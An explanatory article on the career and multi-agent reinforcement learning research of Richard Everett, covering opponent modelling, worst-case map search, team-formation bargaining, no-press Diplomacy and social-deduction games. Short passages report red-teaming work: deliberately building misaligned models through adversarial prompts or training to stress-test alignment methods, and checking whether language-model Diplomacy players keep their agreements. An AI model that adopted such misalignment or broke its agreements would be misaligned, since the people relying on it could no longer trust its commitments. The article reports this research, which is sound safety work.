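# Richard Everett: from machine learning at Oxford to multi-agent research at Google DeepMind

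## Who is Richard Everett, and where have they worked?

Richard Everett is a machine learning researcher who works on multi-agent learning, in which several artificial agents learn in the same setting and affect one another's rewards. They published from the University of Oxford between 2017 and 2019 and then joined DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that became Google DeepMind in 2023. Their papers with DeepMind colleagues are about agents that negotiate over who joins a team, play the board game Diplomacy, or cooperate with people they have never met. Everett also co-wrote a study based on the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Nearly all of this is joint work, some of it by large groups. Tom Everitt and Richard Evans are two other DeepMind researchers with similar names.

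### Learning when others are learning too

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward, which is a number the designer assigns to outcomes.

Suppose two housemates, Ana and Ben, share one bathroom. Each gets up at either seven or half past. A free bathroom is worth two points at seven and three at half past, because of the extra sleep. If they choose the same time, they queue, and neither gets any points.

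If Ana lived alone, a few mornings of trial and error would teach her to get up at half past seven. Because she lives with Ben, the best time depends on when he gets up. Her best response, the policy that earns the most against a given set of other players' policies, is to get up at seven if Ben sleeps late and to sleep late if he gets up at seven.

After a month of late mornings, Ben starts an early shift, and Ana's habit of getting up at seven no longer works, even though the bathroom hasn't changed. This is called non-stationarity, which means that an agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents in it change their behaviour. The problem gets worse when both housemates adjust at the same time. They collide at seven, each decides that half past would have been better, and they collide again at half past the next morning. Each drew a sensible lesson from the day before, but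 it was wrong because the other had changed too. Reinforcement learning methods designed for a single agent usually assume that an action that worked in some situation will keep working there, so old experience can mislead them when other agents are also learning.

Everett's 2017 workshop paper, *Learning Against Non-Stationary Agents with Opponent Modeling & Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the gradual changes that come from other agents' learning, such as Ben drifting five minutes earlier each week, from sudden shifts in their behaviour, such as the one caused by the new job. According to Everett, most work in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had dealt with only one of the two. Everett's Switching Agent Model was an attempt to handle both.

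Instead of relearning from scratch every time, Ana could notice that Ben gets up early whenever his gym bag is by the door. This is opponent modelling, which means building a model of another agent's behaviour in order to predict it and respond to it. The name can mislead, since Ben is hardly an opponent. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of the subject, traces it to early work on competitive games such as chess, and many researchers have kept it for modelling any other agent, including partners. The survey also describes how an agent can use a model to predict what class of behaviour another agent will show, then pick a strategy prepared in advance for that class. Ana needs only two morning routines and a reliable guess about which one today calls for. A model can also be useful without informing the agent's own decisions, as when a chess tutoring program models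 a player to point out weaknesses in their game.

Training often has to happen without Ben. In self-play, a programmer trains an agent against, or together with, copies of itself. This is convenient because the copies are always available and improve at the same rate as the agent. But two copies of a simulated Ana might settle on a private convention, such as giving the later slot to whoever has the larger bedroom. This would work very well between them, but if one of them shared a flat with a real Ben who had never heard of the convention, the queue would return.

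So far the housemates' interests have mostly agreed, since neither wants to queue, but cleaning the bathroom is harder. Suppose a round of cleaning takes three points of effort from whoever does it and gives each housemate two points of comfort. Whatever Ben does, Ana is one point better off not cleaning, and the same holds for Ben. Yet if both clean, each gets one point, and if neither does, each gets zero. This is a social dilemma, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. A better model of Ben does not solve this for Ana, because her best response is the same whatever he does.

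### From Oxford to DeepMind

The dated record of Everett's career consists mostly of papers and the affiliations printed on them.

- 2017: the Switching Agent Model appears at a workshop on learning in the presence of strategic behaviour, part of the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS.
- 2017 to 2019: Everett publishes from Oxford. The work of these years includes the World Agent, which concerns the design of the environments that other agents learn in.
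- ICLR 2019: Everett's first papers with DeepMind colleagues go to this conference, another of the main venues for deep learning.
- 2020: the team-formation paper comes out in the *Artificial Intelligence Journal* and the Diplomacy paper at NeurIPS, dates that the co-author Yoram Bachrach gives for both.
- 2021: Everett and colleagues publish Fictitious Co-Play, a method for training agents to cooperate with people.
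- 2022: Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) publish a survey of their own team's research, with Everett among the authors.
- April 2023: the veil of ignorance study appears. This is also the date of Everett's latest confirmed DeepMind affiliation.
- 2023: *Nature Human Behaviour* publishes "Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning", by Kevin McKee, Everett and five others, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) later cites.
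- July 2025: Everett's name appears in the contributor list of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on a family of Google's AI models.

Everett's Oxford papers overlap in time with the first DeepMind collaborations, so the publication list does not show the year Everett changed employer. Conference papers also tend to appear some months after the work is done, and a printed affiliation can name an employer someone has already left or not yet joined.

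The title and date of any doctoral thesis Everett wrote at Oxford are unconfirmed, as is the name of a supervisor. Stephen Roberts, the professor who leads Oxford's Machine Learning Research Group, is a frequent co-author on Everett's papers from that period. This does not establish that Roberts supervised Everett, because senior academics also write papers with many people whose theses they do not supervise.

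### The Game Theory and Multi-Agent team

The 2022 survey shows most clearly which DeepMind team Everett was on. It has 27 authors, all affiliated with the Game Theory & Multi-Agent Team in London, and was published in a special issue of the journal *AI Communications* on multi-agent systems research in the United Kingdom. Ian Gemp is listed first and Karl Tuyls, the corresponding author, is listed last. The rest are in alphabetical order, so Everett's position in the list doesn't indicate how much they contributed.

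Gemp and colleagues describe a team whose work ranged widely. Its theoretical work included computing approximations to fundamental concepts in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A central concept is equilibrium, a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. Ana and Ben's mornings have three equilibria. In two of them, one housemate takes seven o'clock and the other takes half past. In the third, both choose at random. If Ben sleeps late with probability *p*, Ana earns 2*p* on average by getting up at seven and 3(1 − *p*) by sleeping late, and these are equal when *p* is 3/5. When both sleep late with that probability, neither can gain by changing. This equilibrium is a poor one because each averages 1.2 points, less than the two points for the worse slot, and they meet at the bathroom door on 52% of mornings.

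An equilibrium can therefore be stable and still be bad for everyone in it. If a game has several equilibria, they don't by themselves determine which one a group of learners will reach. The calculations take a minute with two housemates and two choices, but they grow very quickly with the number of players and the length of the game, so researchers look for good approximations.

The team also simulated social dilemmas in "rich spatial environments" (the survey's term). In the cleaning example, Ana makes a single choice about whether to cooperate. In a spatial environment, an agent has to learn from reward how to get to the right place and carry out the series of actions that cooperation requires. Another line of work involved training simulated three-dimensional humanoids on difficult team coordination tasks, where each agent has to control a body as well as work with teammates.

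Gemp and colleagues say a signature aim of the group is to apply DeepMind's resources and expertise in deep reinforcement learning to multi-agent systems in complex environments, and to use those environments as benchmarks for understanding such systems better. They also offer a taxonomy intended to highlight the field's open challenges. One of the survey's keywords is mechanism design, the study of which rules would lead self-interested agents to a good result, rather than how agents should behave under given rules. In the shared flat, a two-point fine for skipping the cleaning would be enough, since without the fine a housemate gains only one point by skipping.

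### Collaborators

Five colleagues come up repeatedly in Everett's DeepMind work. Most of those whose recent posts are on record have changed jobs or subjects since.

Yoram Bachrach works on multi-agent systems, game theory and language processing. Bachrach was at Microsoft Research in Cambridge from 2009 to 2017 and at Google DeepMind from 2018 to 2024, joining DeepMind shortly before Everett's first papers with people there. Bachrach is now a research scientist at Meta's FAIR laboratory in London, focusing on agents built from large language models and on multi-agent reasoning.

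Thore Graepel, a physicist and computer scientist, contributed to AlphaGo, the first program to beat a human professional at the board game Go, and has published widely on multi-agent learning. Graepel left for Altos Labs, which studies how to rejuvenate cells, and later came back. When Graepel joined the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025) described the new trustee as leading a Google DeepMind team on "post-AGI futures". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The London Institute's *Thore Graepel* gives the job title as Distinguished Researcher in AGI Futures.

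Joel Leibo came to DeepMind from computational neuroscience and became known there for research on social dilemmas among learning agents.

Edward Hughes has a doctorate in theoretical physics, on string theory applied to particle scattering, and then moved to deep reinforcement learning and cooperative AI. Two profiles give different current jobs. LSE's *Edward Hughes*, the page for a London School of Economics appointment that runs to February 2027, lists Hughes as a staff research engineer at Google DeepMind. The Foresight Institute's *Ed Hughes* lists Hughes as Chief Scientist at Inherent, a London laboratory building AI to discover new knowledge, and as a former DeepMind employee who co-led its AI Scientist team for a time. The Foresight profile is very probably the more recent, since it describes the DeepMind job as finished.

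Kevin McKee, who co-wrote the team survey and the 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* with Everett, studies cooperation among people and between people and AI. By May 2025, McKee was leading the research reported in *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (Modi, Veerubhotla and colleagues, 2025), which assessed Google's Gemini models for education. The research was part of LearnLM, a project with members from several parts of Google.

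### Everett's present role

Many of the people around Everett have moved, so Everett's membership of a team in 2022 is weak evidence of what they do now. The most recent evidence is the contributor list in *Gemini 2.5*, but it is limited. It names more than 3,000 people across Google, including researchers, engineers and operations staff, in random order and without their roles. Their work ranged from model architecture and training data to infrastructure, evaluation and security.

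The Richard Everett in the Gemini list is probably the same person, although the list is long and gives only a name. At least nine other names from the 2022 team survey also appear in it, including Ian Gemp, Luke Marris, Andrea Tacchetti and McKee. Everett therefore very likely contributed to Gemini in some capacity, as did a good part of their old team. McKee's part in the education research is documented, but Everett is not among that project's core contributors, and nothing connects Everett's entry in the Gemini list with multi-agent learning or any other subject.

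The latest evidence is from July 2025. Whether Everett still works at Google DeepMind is unconfirmed, as are their job title, team and research focus since then.

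## What did Everett study at Oxford?

Everett's main Oxford papers introduced the Switching Agent Model, which helps an agent adapt to others that change their behaviour, and the World Agent, which searches for situations where trained agents do badly. In the same period, Everett worked with DeepMind colleagues on a study of agents that get lost in mazes.

### The Switching Agent Model

After the 2017 workshop, Everett and Stephen Roberts published the Switching Agent Model, or SAM, at a 2018 symposium at Stanford. SAM is meant for an opponent like Ben, who has a few settled routines and can move from one to another without warning. Going by later descriptions, it works in four steps:

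1. The agent observes what the other agent does in each situation and learns to predict its next action. According to Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, the predictor is a Bayesian neural network, a kind of network that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are.
2. The agent learns a best response to the behaviour it has modelled. SAM does this with deep deterministic policy gradient, a reinforcement learning algorithm designed for actions on a continuous scale, such as how far to turn a steering wheel.
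3. The agent stores the model and the response. Over time it builds up a library of the opponents it knows and what to do about each.
4. During play, the agent assumes that one stored model is correct and keeps a running error, which rises when the model predicts badly and decays so that small misses don't add up forever. As Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, SAM infers a switch when this error passes a threshold.

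If Ana sets a low threshold, she abandons a good routine the first time Ben sleeps in, but with a high one she may queue for a week before she accepts that Ben has a new job.

SAM can also learn a new model or recalibrate an old one when it encounters unfamiliar behaviour. It probably handles gradual change by recalibrating, while the threshold is for sudden shifts.

*Metric Policy Representations for Opponent Modeling* (2021) objects that SAM and several similar methods need the opponent's actions or observations during play, which may be unrealistic. A poker player, for example, can't see the cards that led a rival to bet. The paper also argues that one general model covering all opponents is more efficient than a library, because it can place an unfamiliar opponent among the familiar ones without further training.

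Other researchers used a similar idea to help people. Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships*, proved that an assistant with one fixed policy can do arbitrarily worse than one that knows what kind of user it has. One of their methods prepares a pool of best responses, estimates the user's preferences from their actions, and picks the response trained for the nearest match. They tested it on 441 types of simulated user in a small fruit-gathering game, and its worst results were much better than the fixed policies' worst results. Its estimates of users' preferences were sometimes far off, usually because different preferences led to the same behaviour. The assistant still did well in those cases, because knowing what the user would do mattered more than knowing why.

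### How OPS-DeMo fills in the missing rules

Mridul and colleagues criticised SAM because it suits deterministic actions, and because the SAM paper did not specify how the running error decays or define how the agent picks its next response after a switch.

A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same situation, so one wrong prediction is strong evidence that something has changed. Many agents choose partly at random, so a surprising action may be due to chance. Mridul and colleagues built a successor, OPS-DeMo (Online Policy Switch-Detection Model), that accounts for this randomness.

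Suppose Ana has two stored policies for Ben. "Early Ben" gets up at seven with probability 0.9, and "late Ben" does so with probability 0.1. In OPS-DeMo, the error for an observed action is 1 minus its probability under the policy Ana currently assumes. If she assumes early Ben, the error is 0.1 when Ben gets up at seven and 0.9 when he gets up later.

Even if Ana is right about Ben, some error is normal. If the policy gives each action *i* a probability *pᵢ*, the expected error is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), here 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If she is wrong, OPS-DeMo treats all *n* actions as equally likely, which gives an expected error of (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 0.5 with two actions. The decay is a weighted average of the two:

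decay = *α* × (expected error if right) + (1 − *α*) × (expected error if wrong)

With *α* set to 0.9, this comes to 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.212. Each morning Ana adds the new error to her running total and subtracts the decay, keeping the total between zero and the threshold. A seven o'clock start lowers the total by 0.112 and a late start raises it by 0.688. The effect of one odd morning disappears within a week of normal ones. But if the total is at zero and the threshold is 2, three late starts in a row signal a switch.

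Ana also keeps a total for late Ben. It had stayed at the threshold of 2, but three late starts have brought it down to 1.664. OPS-DeMo picks the stored policy with the lowest total, so she now assumes late Ben. OPS-DeMo also halves that policy's total to 0.832 so that she doesn't switch again too soon.

Treating all actions as equally likely is crude, since Ben has adopted a new routine and isn't choosing at random. But the assumption only affects the speed of the decay, and a designer can reduce its weight by raising *α*. With a higher *α*, the method detects a switch sooner but raises more false alarms. Mridul and colleagues tried values from 0.8 to 0.99 and found that the method identified the current policy more often with the higher ones.

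Their main experiment used a 10 × 10 grid where two predators earn 100 points for catching two prey. One predator changed its target every 100 steps, and the other had to work out which prey was left for it. Over 25 runs of 1,000 episodes each, the predator with OPS-DeMo averaged 89.97 points per episode. A predator trained with a standard algorithm and no model of its partner averaged 60.14. The standard predator usually did well, but sometimes the pair failed to catch both prey within the 40 steps allowed and lost the 100 points, so its scores varied much more. Their standard deviation was 53.02, compared with 18.79 for OPS-DeMo.

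This is good evidence that tracking a partner's policy helps when the partner keeps switching. Mridul and colleagues left SAM out of the comparison, citing its undefined decay, so the results do not show that OPS-DeMo beats SAM. The test conditions were also favorable, because the partner had only two policies and both were already in the library.

### The World Agent

To keep agents from memorising a single map, developers often train them on thousands of randomly generated maps, then report their average score on more random maps. This makes rare failures easy to miss. If one map in 10,000 made an agent fail, a test on 1,000 random maps would miss it about 90% of the time. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) makes the same point and warns that standard testing "can create a false sense of safety".

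Everett addressed this by searching for the bad maps. *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which he wrote with Adam Cobb, Andrew Markham and Stephen Roberts, also at Oxford, was published as a three-page abstract at a conference on autonomous agents (Everett, Cobb et al., 2019). The full-length text is the manuscript submitted to the conference, which has the same title.

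A map has too many details to adjust one at a time, so the World Agent starts with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The first network compresses a map into 10 numbers, and the second rebuilds the map from them. The team trained one autoencoder on 10,000 racing tracks and another on 10,000 maps for a harvesting game. Once trained, the second network can turn 10 new numbers into a new map.

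An optimiser then searches for useful lists. It proposes numbers, builds the maps, runs the trained agents on each map eight times, and uses the average results to choose what to try next. The goal can be the lowest reward, the highest reward or another measure, such as the fewest crashes. The team compared two optimisers. An evolution strategy, which keeps the best candidates and varies them, found tracks that were worse for the racing agent. Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical picture of where good candidates are likely to be, needed only a fifth as many samples, which makes it attractive when each test run is slow or expensive.

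In the racing game, an agent receives a reward for speed and a large penalty for leaving the track. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.87 on 1,000 random tracks. But the World Agent found a track full of sharp corners where the agent kept crashing and scored 0.13. On the best track, a simple loop close to a rectangle, the agent scored 0.99.

The harvesting game is a social dilemma with four agents, each rewarded only for what it collects. Resources grow back faster when other resources are nearby, so the group does better in the long run if everyone leaves some untouched. The group's reward averaged 0.61 on random maps, but was 0.05 on the worst map found and 0.92 on the best.

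The low racing score is better evidence of a weakness in the agent than the low harvesting score. The worst harvesting map spread the resources out so that none benefited from having neighbours, and even perfect agents would have collected less there. Much of the drop from 0.61 to 0.05 may therefore be due to the map. On the racing track, a careful driver could presumably slow down for the corners, but the manuscript does not report the best score that any driver could get there.

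### Retraining on chosen maps

The World Agent can also choose training maps for new agents. For racing, Everett and colleagues collected tracks where the original agent crashed more than half the time and trained a new agent on them. On random tracks, the new agent's crash rate was 0.04, compared with 0.11 for the original, but it drove more slowly and received 5% less reward. That trade-off seems worthwhile if crashes matter. However, these results show only average performance. The team did not run a new search against the retrained agent, so how badly it would do on its own worst track is unknown. They left further rounds of searching and training to future work.

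For harvesting, the team gave one of the four agents a beam that tagged any agent it hit, removing it for 25 steps. With ordinary training, this agent tagged the others often and kept the resources for itself. The team then picked out maps where nobody got tagged in a whole episode and trained fresh agents on them. Back on random maps, conflict, a measure of how long agents spend tagged out, fell from 0.51 to 0.05. Equality rose from 0.33 to 0.78, but total group reward fell.

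Equality here means 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

Equality = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*|) / (2*N* Σᵢ *Rᵢ*)

*N* is the number of agents and *Rᵢ* is the reward of agent *i*. Suppose four agents earn 10, 2, 2 and 2. The first agent's reward differs from each of the others by 8, and the formula counts every pair twice, so the differences add up to 48. The total reward is 16, so the denominator is 2 × 4 × 16 = 128. The Gini coefficient is 48/128 = 0.375, and equality is 0.625.

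If one of four agents takes a share *s* of the reward and the other three split the rest evenly, the formula reduces to 1.25 − *s*. A rise from 0.33 to 0.78 would then mean the richest agent's share fell from 92% to 47%, compared with an equal share of 25%. This is a rough guide, because the team rescaled its reported measures to run from 0 to 1 and other patterns of reward can give the same score.

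### Did the armed agent learn restraint?

On most of the maps without conflict, walls separated the armed agent from the other three, so its shots hit nobody. A wasted shot earned nothing and used up a step the agent could have used to harvest, so training gave it no reason to keep firing. It carried the habit of not firing over to the random maps, where it could often reach the others.

Everett and colleagues give much the same explanation, that the agent never learns to associate tagging with more reward. This is a gap in what the agent learned rather than restraint, since a restrained agent would have learned that tagging brings more reward and still not do it. The retrained agent had the same selfish reward as before, and tagging was still as valuable on open maps. If it kept learning there, it would probably fire by chance now and then, get more reward with a rival out of the way, and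 become aggressive again. The team's experiments did not test this, which would require continuing the agent's training on ordinary maps and measuring how quickly conflict returned.

The drop in group reward is also evidence against the idea that the agents were cooperating. When an armed agent drives the others away, fewer agents harvest, and the resources have more time to recover. Without the tagging, all four could harvest freely, and they apparently took too much. Their rewards were more equal, but they had not solved the social dilemma, which would have required each agent to leave some resources unharvested.

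The submitted manuscript connects the experiment to a larger hope that a powerful AI would "fairly share resources with human users" rather than exploit them. Hiding the benefits of exploitation during training might be enough for a system that stops learning before anyone uses it and only encounters familiar situations. The approach looks fragile for a powerful and general AI, which could work out the benefits later.

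### Failures in simple mazes

Everett's maze study with DeepMind colleagues overlapped with the World Agent, and the manuscript cites the study as anonymous concurrent work because the study was still under review. Ruderman (2019) presented it that May at a workshop on safe machine learning. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues tested agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view. Agents had recently matched people's average performance on this task. The team changed the structure of the mazes to search for those where the agents performed worst.

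They found mazes where the agents failed to reach the goal at all, and some of these were surprisingly simple. This result is more telling than the one from the harvesting game because a simple maze is clearly solvable, so the failure must come from the agent.

When one agent failed in a maze, others tended to fail there too, even those with very different network designs. This suggests a shared cause, most likely the training mazes. An agent that has rarely seen a certain kind of layout may never learn to handle it, however easy it is. Changing the network or combining several is therefore less likely to help than it would be if each agent had its own weaknesses. Unlike the Oxford team, Ruderman and colleagues focused on finding failures and did not include retraining in their study.

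### Worst-case testing in 2025 and 2026

The World Agent could only find racing tracks that resembled its training data. The program replaced every track it built with the most similar one from the original track generator, to make sure it was valid. Large language models allow a much wider search. Zuidberg Dos Martires and Loutfi (2026) describe COvolve, a system where language models write both the environments and the agents' policies as Python code. It treats the two sides as players in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. New environments expose weaknesses in the current policies, the policies improve, and the process repeats. This is close to the repeated rounds that Everett and colleagues had left for future work.

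Other recent work handles impossible maps by changing the score. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures worst-case suboptimality, which is how far an agent falls short of the best achievable result in the setting where that gap is largest. Its tests include sets of up to 100 random mazes, and in every second maze a wall cuts off all the goals. A score based on reward alone would make those mazes look like the agent's worst failures, but suboptimality doesn't penalize the agent for missing goals that no policy could reach.

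That paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an agent's behaviour the rewards that would explain it. Everett had already co-written two papers on inferring what drives observed agents, one with Hendricks and colleagues in 2017 and one with Cobb and colleagues in 2018.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) argues for using methods from neuroscience to study agents' behaviour and the activity inside their networks, partly because reward is a poor measure of some desirable behaviour. The armed harvester's low conflict score, for example, would be the same whether it had learned restraint or had never discovered what the beam could do.

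The UK's AI Security Institute wants researchers to stress-test alignment methods, which are meant to make AI systems behave as intended, by varying the agent instead of the map. Researchers deliberately build misaligned models, for example through adversarial prompts or reinforcement learning, and check whether a method can train the bad behaviour away. The institute wants these models to be as diverse as possible.

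## How did Everett's DeepMind work train agents to negotiate and cooperate?

Most of Everett's DeepMind papers study groups larger than a pair like Ana and Ben. In these groups, an agent may also have to choose its partners, bargain with them, or work out which of them to trust.

### Forming a team and splitting the reward

Suppose three removal firms have 4, 3 and 2 vans, and a job needs at least 5. No firm can do the job alone, but any two can. Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020), in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to bargain over problems like this, where they have to agree on who is in the team and how to split the fee.

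Game theorists call this a weighted voting game. Each agent has a weight, here its number of vans, and a team wins if its total weight reaches a quota. The firm with 4 vans may look strongest, but it needs a partner as much as the others do, and the others can manage without it. The Shapley value, a standard measure of a fair share, takes this into account. It is each member's average contribution over all the orders in which the group could assemble:

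*φᵢ* = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over all *n*! orders, *S* is the set of agents who joined before agent *i*, and *v* is 1 for a winning team and 0 for any other. Three firms can join in six orders. In every order, the first firm isn't enough and the second completes the team, so the second gets the credit. Each firm comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third. If the job needed 6 vans, the two smaller firms could no longer do it together, so the largest firm's value would rise to two thirds and the others would have one sixth each.

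Bachrach and colleagues built two bargaining games on this foundation. In Propose-Accept, a randomly chosen agent proposes a team and a division of the reward. If every member of the team accepts, the deal is binding and the game ends. If anyone declines, the game has a fixed chance of ending with no reward for anyone. Otherwise, a new randomly chosen agent makes a proposal. In Team Patches, agents move around a grid and each sets the share it demands. A deal closes when the agents standing on one coloured patch have enough combined weight and their demands total no more than the reward.

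The agents played in groups of five, with weights averaging about 6 and a quota of 15. After 500,000 training games of Propose-Accept, the team compared them with two hand-written bots, one that divided rewards in proportion to weight and one that divided them in proportion to Shapley values. A learned agent received 0.203 of the reward on average, while the bots received 0.178 and 0.185 when they took its place. Five agents sharing one reward can't average more than 0.2 each, so 0.203 is slightly too high, but the learned agents would still be ahead at 0.2.

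The bots were weak opponents, however. Half the time, each bot rejected offers that exactly matched its measure of fairness, and every rejection risked leaving it with nothing. Bachrach and colleagues say a well-tuned bot might win, and claim only that their agents negotiate sensibly. The main advantage of their method is that nobody has to write a new bot when the bargaining rules change.

### How closely did the shares match the Shapley value?

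In both games, the agents' average shares were close to their Shapley values. Each agent was trained to maximise its own reward, so this reflects bargaining power and not a sense of fairness. The match was worse when power was very unequal, with strong agents getting less than their Shapley values and weak agents getting more.

Two checks counted against the explanation that the agents deviated because they couldn't work out how strong they were. A small neural network learned to predict Shapley values accurately when the team trained it on the correct values, and agents that could see everyone's Shapley value during play still deviated in the same way.

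The bargaining rules could also matter, since the Shapley value doesn't account for them. The team solved a version of Propose-Accept with a fixed number of rounds by working backwards from the last one. With weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 and a quota of 1, rational players would expect 31.5% for each strong agent and 12.4% for each weak one, compared with Shapley values of 30% and 13.3%. The rules favour strong agents in this example, the opposite of what happened with the learned agents. That makes non-stationarity, with all five agents changing their policies at once, a more likely cause.

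In Team Patches, the heaviest agent's share also fell when it started further from the patches, because the others had time to make a deal without it. The Shapley value does not account for this effect.

### Diplomacy without talking

In the board game Diplomacy, no agreement is binding. Seven players control armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and a player wins by holding a majority of its 34 supply centres. Players write their orders in secret, then all the units move at once. If France and Germany each send one unit into Burgundy, neither gets in. A second French unit can support the first so that it succeeds, unless Italy attacks the supporting unit. Players therefore need each other's help, and in the "no-press" version they have to coordinate without talking.

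Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* that Diplomacy has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders per turn, compared with fewer than 100 legal moves in chess. A Diplomacy player also can't see the other six players' orders, so properly checking even one plan would mean considering a huge number of replies.

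The team began with a network that imitated human play. It was an improved version of DipNet, which Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, had trained on more than 150,000 human games. Standard reinforcement learning had done little to improve DipNet. Anthony and colleagues used a method called sampled best response instead:

1. Draw a small set of candidate orders from policies learned so far, including the one that imitates people.
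2. Draw several guesses at what the other six players will do.
3. Work out the result of each candidate against each guess, and use a second network to estimate how good each new position is.
4. Play the candidate with the best average.

The agents played many games this way. The team then trained the networks to predict the chosen orders and the games' results, and repeated the process with the improved networks. The human games were important because nearly all orders drawn at random from 10²¹ combinations would be useless.

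Of the three variants, iterated best response (IBR) responds only to the latest policy, so it can cycle, with each policy beating only the one before. The other two approximate fictitious play, in which players respond to the mixture of their opponents' past strategies. FPPI-1 trains its network to imitate the average of past responses. FPPI-2 imitates only the newest response, which it calculates against a random selection of past policies.

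In the scores below, a win counts as 1, and survivors split that point equally if the game runs out of time. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

| Method | One new agent against six DipNets | One DipNet against six new agents |
|---|---|---|
| IBR | 20.7% | 1.8% |
| FPPI-1 | 26.4% | 2.3% |
| FPPI-2 | 19.4% | 0.8% |

FPPI-1 did best as a single agent playing against DipNets, but FPPI-2 did best against the other new agents. All of them had serious weaknesses, and an opponent designed to exploit them scored as much as 48% against six copies of the same agent. The paper lists Everett among eight people who designed and implemented the evaluation methods, one of the few times the record shows which part of a large project Everett worked on.

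### Later Diplomacy systems

Only four months later, *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) reported a program that played at human level.

Another program, DORA, learned without any human games. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), it was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone except copies of itself. This is the problem with Ana's private convention about the larger bedroom. One remedy is to reward an agent for staying close to human habits. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, give the rule in this form:

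*π*(*a*) ∝ exp{*β* log *τ*(*a*) + *Q*(*a*)}

Here *π*(*a*) is the probability of choosing orders *a*, *τ*(*a*) is their probability under a policy that imitates people, and *Q*(*a*) is their expected reward. The agent ignores human habits if *β* is zero and copies them if *β* is very large.

Meta's Diplodocus and Cicero, both from 2022, used methods of this kind. Diplodocus played without talking, and Zijlstra, an expert opponent, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that it used strategies experienced players would usually avoid. Cicero played the full game, negotiating in ordinary English. It inferred other players' intentions from its conversations with them and wrote messages to support its plans. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* reports that over 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played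 more than one game. According to Meta's *AI GAMEPLAY* page, it faced 82 people and sent about 130 messages per game.

Xu and colleagues then adapted a general language model to choose orders for one unit at a time rather than all units together. It beat Cicero at the no-press game with about 1.5% as much training data, although they estimated Cicero's data from the computing power it used. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software for testing any language model on the full game. After each negotiation, the software prompts the model to record which moves it has agreed to and whether it will carry them out.

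### Deciding whom to trust

*Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, including Everett, 2022) describes a game in which four Crewmates gather fuel for a ship while one Impostor, who knows everyone's role, tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. Unlike Diplomacy players, who know which country everyone is playing for, the Crewmates know only their own roles.

When a Crewmate sees the beam from a safe distance, or after 200 steps without a vote, all active players move to a voting room, where they can't talk. For 25 steps they can vote, see how the others are voting and change their own votes. Anyone with at least half the final votes goes to jail.

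The researchers used a form of opponent modelling. During training, each agent's network had to predict who the Impostor was, and the researchers corrected it with the true answer. During play, the agents had only their own observations. Ten training runs under the same rules ended in three different ways:

- In five runs, the Impostor usually won by freezing the Crewmates.
- In three, the Crewmates usually won by voting the Impostor out.
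- In two, they usually won by collecting enough fuel.

Whichever team became good first won so quickly that the other had little chance to learn how to respond. Without the prediction training, all ten runs ended with the Impostor mostly winning by freezing.

In the fuel-collecting runs, the Crewmates worked in two pairs, and partners tended to vote alike. Pairing up lets a surviving partner identify the attacker, which is why human players of the similar game *Among Us* also use a buddy system. The agents' judgment was far from perfect. In one game, the Impostor tried to freeze a pink Crewmate and missed, but the group voted out the Crewmate. The Impostor then missed a green Crewmate, which immediately voted against it and kept doing so until another Crewmate switched sides and the Impostor lost.

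In each run, the same five agents trained together, always in the same roles. The Crewmates may therefore have learned the habits of one particular Impostor, and the experiments don't show how they would do against an Impostor they hadn't trained with.

### Training for unfamiliar partners

Everett was joint first author of *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021), a study of this problem that used four small games: harvesting apples, driving through traffic, cooking soup and capturing a flag.

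They first varied the number of training levels from 1 to 10,000, then tested the agents on 100 new ones. More variety helped in every game, and with about 1,000 levels the agents did roughly as well on new levels as on familiar ones. But more variety sometimes made agents worse on a familiar level. In capture the flag, agents trained on 100 levels had a skill rating of 1,245 on a level that all the agents had trained on, while those trained on 10,000 levels had a rating of 1,124.

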